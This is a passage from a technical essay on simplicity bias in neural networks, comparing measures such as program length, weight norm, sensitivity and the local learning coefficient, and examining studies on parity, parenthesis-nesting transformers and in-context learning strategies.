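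| Measure | What makes a function simple | What else the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | A short program computes it | The programming language |
| Circuit size | A circuit with few logic gates computes it | The types of gate allowed |
| Weight norm | A network can compute it with few or small weights | The architecture and the norm |
| Volume of weight space | A large share of random weight settings compute it | The architecture and the distribution of the weights |
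| Sensitivity | Small changes to the input rarely change the output | What counts as a small change |
| Local learning coefficient | Many nearby weight settings have almost the same loss | The architecture and the particular solution |

The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the coefficient. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d dimensions has λ = d/2, while a solution that leaves many weights free to vary has a smaller λ.

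Under this measure, if two solutions fit n ambiguous examples equally well, the posterior odds between their regions grow roughly as n^Δλ, where Δλ is the difference between their coefficients. With Δλ = 0.5, going from a thousand ambiguous examples to a million would shift the effective gap by five bits. A prior over whole functions, with a likelihood that counts only right and wrong answers, predicts no shift. Training many seeds on ambiguous sets of very different sizes could therefore help distinguish the two accounts.

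*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) proposes another measure of simplicity, the effective degree of a polynomial fitted to a trained network. This measure tracked generalisation throughout training and predicted it better than sharpness did. However, a measure can predict how well networks generalise on average without ranking two rules that both fit the data.

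### A short program that networks rarely compute

The parity function shows how far these measures can disagree. It returns 1 if a string of bits has an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. In Python, `sum(x)%2` computes it in eight characters. The majority function, which returns true if more than half of the n bits are ones, takes ten characters, `sum(x)>n/2`. At eight bits per character, parity is 16 bits shorter, so a sampler with β = 1 would favour it by 65,536 to 1.

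Measuring simplicity by sensitivity reverses the order, making majority simpler than parity. Changing the majority of a typical 1,000-bit string takes about 13 well-chosen bit flips, while flipping any single bit changes the parity. A single artificial neuron can compute majority by adding up its inputs and comparing the total with a threshold, but it can't compute parity.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved that random networks favour insensitive functions. They studied very wide networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes. For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the nearest string in the other class is on average at least

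√(n / (2π ln n))

changes away. They also proved that the number of random changes needed to switch the class grows in proportion to n, and their simulations put it at about n/3. The table applies these results to strings of 1,000 bits.

| Function | Changes to reach the nearest string in the other class | Random changes before the class switches |
|---|---|---|
| Typical random network | At least 4.8 on average | About 330 |
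| Function picked at random from all functions | 1 | 2 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 |

De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of a random network computing parity falls exponentially as n grows. Parity's shortest program barely gets longer, because the only part that grows is the number n written in it. The mismatch between probability and program length therefore eventually exceeds any constant c, and no fixed programming language can remove it. The insensitive functions that random networks produce all have low Kolmogorov complexity, but so do many very sensitive functions, including parity.

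Parity is simple by some of the other measures but complex by others. A circuit needs only n − 1 exclusive-or gates to compute it, whereas nearly all functions of n bits need at least about 2^n/n gates. For 20 bits, that is 19 gates against more than 50,000. But as a polynomial in inputs of +1 and −1, parity is the product of all the inputs, so it has the highest possible degree.

Random networks are only the starting point of training, but parity is also hard to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews work on k-parity, the parity of k chosen bits. Shoshani and Shamir proved in 2025 that learning a fixed parity with one hidden layer of ReLU units becomes exponentially harder as k grows. Other researchers showed that two-layer networks can learn k-parity with a variant of SGD. Networks can therefore learn parity under some conditions, but the length of its eight-character program doesn't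 indicate how much harder it is to learn than majority.

### How the activation function changes the ranking

The theorems of De Palma and colleagues hold for other activation functions too, but the distances can become much smaller. With tanh, for example, they can shrink exponentially with the number of hidden layers. Which functions count as simple for a network therefore depends on its activation function, a design detail that is not part of any program for computing those functions.

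In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed this detail. They represented an activation function as about 50 points joined by straight lines and searched for the shape that made networks generalise best. For each candidate shape, they trained a network from new random weights, tested it on held-out data and adjusted the points. They measured the trained network's complexity by its total variation, which is how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

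On image classification, the search found activation functions close to the smooth variants of ReLU already in common use. On tabular data and regression tasks, the best activation functions differed from ReLU and led networks to learn more complex functions. When networks could solve an image task using different features, the activation function influenced which features they used. So networks that differ only in their activation function can favour different rules when trained on the same data.

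On photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions differed in accuracy even at the same complexity, as measured by total variation. Teney and colleagues infer that complexity is only one aspect of a network's inductive bias.

### Counting or nesting parentheses

The most direct test of a universal ranking comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, who trained 270 transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit their training data:

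- **Counting rule:** accept the string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- **Nesting rule:** accept the string if, in addition, no closing parenthesis comes before its partner.

Half the training strings satisfied both rules, as "(()())" does, and half satisfied neither. The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. The counting rule accepts all of them and the nesting rule rejects them all. Li and colleagues scored rejection as correct, so a network that follows the counting rule gets 0% and one that follows the nesting rule gets 100%.

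The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, including zero. For each of these 18 settings, the researchers trained 15 networks by combining five sets of initial weights with three orders of the training data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

| Layers | Networks | Exactly 0% (counting) | At least 90% (close to nesting) | About 55% (first-symbol rule) |
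|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

No one-layer network learned nesting. Two-layer networks tended towards it, and only 2% scored below 20%. Three-layer networks varied greatly, and 20 scored below 10%. The number of attention heads made no significant difference. Only three of the 270 networks rejected every string in the test, so "nesting" here usually means a strong tendency.

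The last column shows a third behaviour that nobody had designed into the task. Eighteen one-layer networks accepted unfamiliar strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. They can't have judged familiar strings by the first character alone, because that would misclassify half of those that break both rules. Li and colleagues suggest that this behaviour is left over from an early stage of training, and that these networks learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

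Weight decay removed this leftover rule. Without weight decay, 18 of the 30 one-layer networks followed it and the other 12 counted. With weight decay, all 60 counted. The effective gap went from about half a bit in favour of the leftover rule to at least four bits against it. This makes sense if weight decay penalises unnecessary machinery, since using one rule for familiar strings and another for unfamiliar ones takes more machinery than always counting.

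Weight decay's effect on the two main rules is harder to fit into one ranking of simplicity. It strengthened the preference for counting in networks with one or three layers, but the preference for nesting in networks with two. If weight decay always favours the simpler rule, counting must be simpler for networks with one or three layers, and nesting for networks with two. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the network's settings.

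Program length cannot reproduce this pattern. Both programs keep a running total, adding one for each opening parenthesis and subtracting one for each closing one, and check that it ends at zero. The nesting program must also check that the total never goes below zero. If this extra check takes only five characters, it adds 40 bits, and a sampler with β = 1 would learn nesting about once in a trillion runs. In a language that made nesting shorter, the prediction would fit two-layer networks better but fail for three-layer networks with weight decay.

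A defender of a universal ranking could respond in two ways. The first is that one-layer networks may be unable to represent nesting well enough, in which case their agreement is little evidence about simplicity, though the contrast between two and three layers would remain. The second is that weight decay may also affect training in ways unrelated to simplicity. This second response preserves the ranking but makes it less useful, because the ranking would no longer predict which rule weight decay favours.

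A measure that depends on the architecture can account for differences between depths, but not between seeds. Networks with identical settings sometimes differed by more than 90 percentage points, and the initial weights and the order of the data contributed about equally. For those settings, either any measure that gives each rule a single value must rate the two rules as nearly tied, or something besides the measured simplicity must determine the outcome.

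Li and colleagues could often tell which rule a network had learned by studying how it processed familiar strings. They looked for attention heads that treat a position differently when closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to that point. Among the networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the unfamiliar strings, and 68% of those that scored above 50% had such a head. A similar method worked for 79 transformers trained on question formation, where the corresponding figures were 76% and 85%. These methods identify the rule a trained network has learned, but they do not predict how many seeds will learn each rule.

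Even the link between these heads and the nesting rule was indirect. When Li and colleagues forced all the attention heads to attend equally to every position, some networks followed the nesting rule less closely and others more closely. This suggests that some of the heads associated with a preference for nesting actually weaken it.

### Weight norms and program length

Several recent theories start from a measure of simplicity and then derive or test its consequences, which guards against choosing a measure to fit the result. Two of them relate the size of a network's weights to the size of a computation.

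Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates circuit size to a weighted sum of the absolute weights in a residual network, whose layers add to a running result instead of replacing it. The theory covers functions for which halving the permitted error requires a circuit more than four times as large. For these functions, minimising the weighted sum finds a circuit whose size is at most roughly the square of the smallest possible size. If 1,000 gates are enough, the guarantee allows about a million, which is far too loose to distinguish between two short rules.

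Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a tighter result for looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and so can run any program. The weights can take only certain values, spaced δ apart. For a weight vector θ that computes f,

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If every weight is 0, δ or −δ, the quantity on the left is just the number of non-zero weights.

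Each half of the proof converts one kind of description into the other. A program can describe a network by listing its non-zero weights. If there are n of them, giving the position of each takes about log n bits. Conversely, a network can store a program in the positions of the non-zero weights in a large grid, so each of these weights can encode many bits even though its value encodes very few.

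The theorem barely distinguishes functions whose shortest programs differ by only a few bits. For a function whose shortest program is a million bits long, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, and ten more bits add less than half a weight. Since the number of non-zero weights is a whole number, two functions ten bits apart could easily have the same minimum. A measure based on weight norm could therefore rate them as equally simple, even though a ten-bit gap in program length implies near-unanimity among seeds.

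The formula is also accurate only for enormous programs. For a program of a million bits, it gives 50,000 non-zero weights, but the construction in Musat's proof uses about 375,000. Even at 2^100 bits, the construction would use about 36% more than the formula gives. A better construction may come closer, but rules for parentheses or English questions are far smaller than the programs for which the theorem becomes precise.

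The theorem also doesn't predict how often each function appears. It concerns the smallest norm a network needs to compute a function, whereas the frequencies depend on all the weight settings that training can reach. Musat considered ever larger looped networks whose weights are drawn independently at random. If the expected number of non-zero weights keeps growing, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network ever produces output. He concludes that a match between priors doesn't easily follow from the match between complexities, and leaves open whether some kinds of random weights would produce a sensible prior over programs.

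Actual training may not get close to the minimum norm either. When Das and colleagues trained image classifiers with plain SGD at a low learning rate, the final norm depended on the size of the initial weights. Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, moved networks with different initial weight sizes towards a similar norm. With Adam, mean test accuracy varied by only 4.3 percentage points across those initial sizes, far less than with plain SGD. Whether weight norm is the right measure may therefore depend on the optimiser.

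### Using the network as the language

The description lengths in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* need no programming language, because they come from the learner itself. The length L is the total number of extra bits that a network needs when it encodes each new label after training only on the earlier ones:

L ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ p_final(yᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ)]

where pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the network gave to label i before seeing it, and p_final(yᵢ) is the probability that the fully trained network gives to the same label. If the early predictions cost an extra half bit per label for the first 1,000 labels and nothing after that, L is 500 bits. Anything that helps the network learn a feature faster shortens its description, including pretraining and a suitable architecture.

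These lengths predicted when networks changed their main feature, but the theory treats the learner as a minimiser. All seeds should then agree except at an exact tie, so the theory as it stands doesn't predict what fraction of seeds will rely mainly on each feature.

One could add a sampler to estimate what proportion of seeds will choose each rule, but the estimates would have to be much more precise. An average error of a hundredth of a bit per label adds up to ten bits over 1,000 labels. The researchers also retrained the network at only a few training-set sizes, spaced increasingly far apart, and used each version to predict a whole block of labels. This is enough to find roughly where the preferred feature changes, but probably too coarse to predict whether 60% or 95% of seeds will choose one rule.

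### A fitted exponent for complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a theory with probabilities. In-context learning is a network's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. In one of the paper's three experiments, each input is a series of balls drawn from one of D urns, and a transformer must predict the next ball. It could use a memorising strategy, which covers only the D urns from training, or a generalising strategy, which allows any mixture of balls.

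Memorising predicts the training sequences better, but its description must include all D urns. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each strategy's description length K by compressing its code and data with several programs and taking the smallest result. The log-odds in favour of memorising after N steps of training are then

η = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^b − K_G^b)

where ΔL is the memorising strategy's advantage in average loss, and K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorising and generalising strategies. Researchers fit the constants α, γ and b to the behaviour of trained networks. The exponent b stands for the difference between complexity on paper and complexity for a transformer, and it can shrink large gaps dramatically. Suppose K_M is 10,000 bits and K_G is 2,000.

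| Exponent b | Effective gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 bits |
| 0.5 | 55 bits |
| 0.2 | 1.7 bits |

With b = 1, the memorising strategy would have no chance until it had gained a huge advantage in loss, whereas with b = 0.2 the two strategies would be nearly tied from the start. An exponent fitted after seeing the outcome could therefore explain almost any single result.

Wurgaft and colleagues guard against this by fitting the three constants to some combinations of training time and number of tasks, then predicting others. For linear regression, the model explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on average. It also predicted that the time before a network switches from generalising to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and experiments broadly confirmed this. Widening part of the network made the fitted exponent fall exponentially, so the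 complexity penalty was weaker in wider networks. This is further evidence that program length needs a correction for each architecture.

The probabilities in this model describe the mix of strategies within a single network, not frequencies across seeds. If the model gives memorising a probability of 70%, it predicts that each network will use a blend, with a weight of 70% on memorising and 30% on generalising. A theory of seeds would predict that 70% of networks memorise and 30% generalise. The average over many runs could be the same, but the first theory predicts one cluster of networks and the second predicts two. Blending fits these in-context tasks, whereas stable runs in question formation nearly always end with one rule or the other.

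Wurgaft and colleagues describe the simple relation between program length and a transformer's complexity as a crucial limitation. They suggest replacing it with a measure that depends on the architecture, such as an estimate of how many parameters a solution effectively uses. But Carroll and colleagues, who already use such a measure in a related account, can make only qualitative predictions because they can't calculate it directly for an idealised strategy.

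### A measure that fits every outcome

None of these theories predicts how seeds will split between two rules. Someone could work backwards from an observed split to a measure of simplicity that predicts it, but this would be as circular as inferring a near-tie from the split it is meant to explain.

Sterkenburg makes a more general version of this point about Solomonoff's theory. For any computable prediction method, there is a general-purpose language in which that method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal. So unless the language is fixed first, any behavior by a network is compatible with the claim that it approximates the ideal.

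Measuring simplicity relative to each run's own starting point would make the reply even emptier. Training is deterministic once the seed is fixed, so one could call whatever rule a run reaches "the simplest from there". Every run would then show the strongest possible preference for simplicity, and divergence between seeds could never count as evidence against that preference.

Musat mentions one attempt to reduce this freedom, a 2026 proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues to favour programs that are short given all the information already available. For fine-tuning, that information would presumably include the pretrained network. The proposal rules out languages designed around a particular result, but someone still has to decide which information counts as available and how a program may use it.

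Sensitivity does better on this test, at least for parity. Its definition doesn't involve neural networks, and the proof of the theorem about random networks doesn't require data on which functions they compute. But no one seems to have used sensitivity to predict a split between rival rules.

The parentheses task would be a good place to try such a forecast, using the description lengths that a network itself defines. Researchers could train some networks on strings that clearly follow the counting rule and others on strings that clearly follow the nesting rule, at each depth and strength of weight decay. The excess bits would give a predicted gap for each of the 18 settings before anyone looked at the ambiguous runs. To match the results of Li and colleagues, nesting should take fewer bits than counting in two-layer networks and more bits than counting in three-layer networks with weight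 decay.

There is already some reason to doubt that this measure would work. Li and colleagues found that networks generally took longer to settle on nesting than on counting, which suggests that nesting is harder to learn. If that also holds for two-layer networks trained on unambiguous strings, the measure would favour counting where the networks lean towards nesting.
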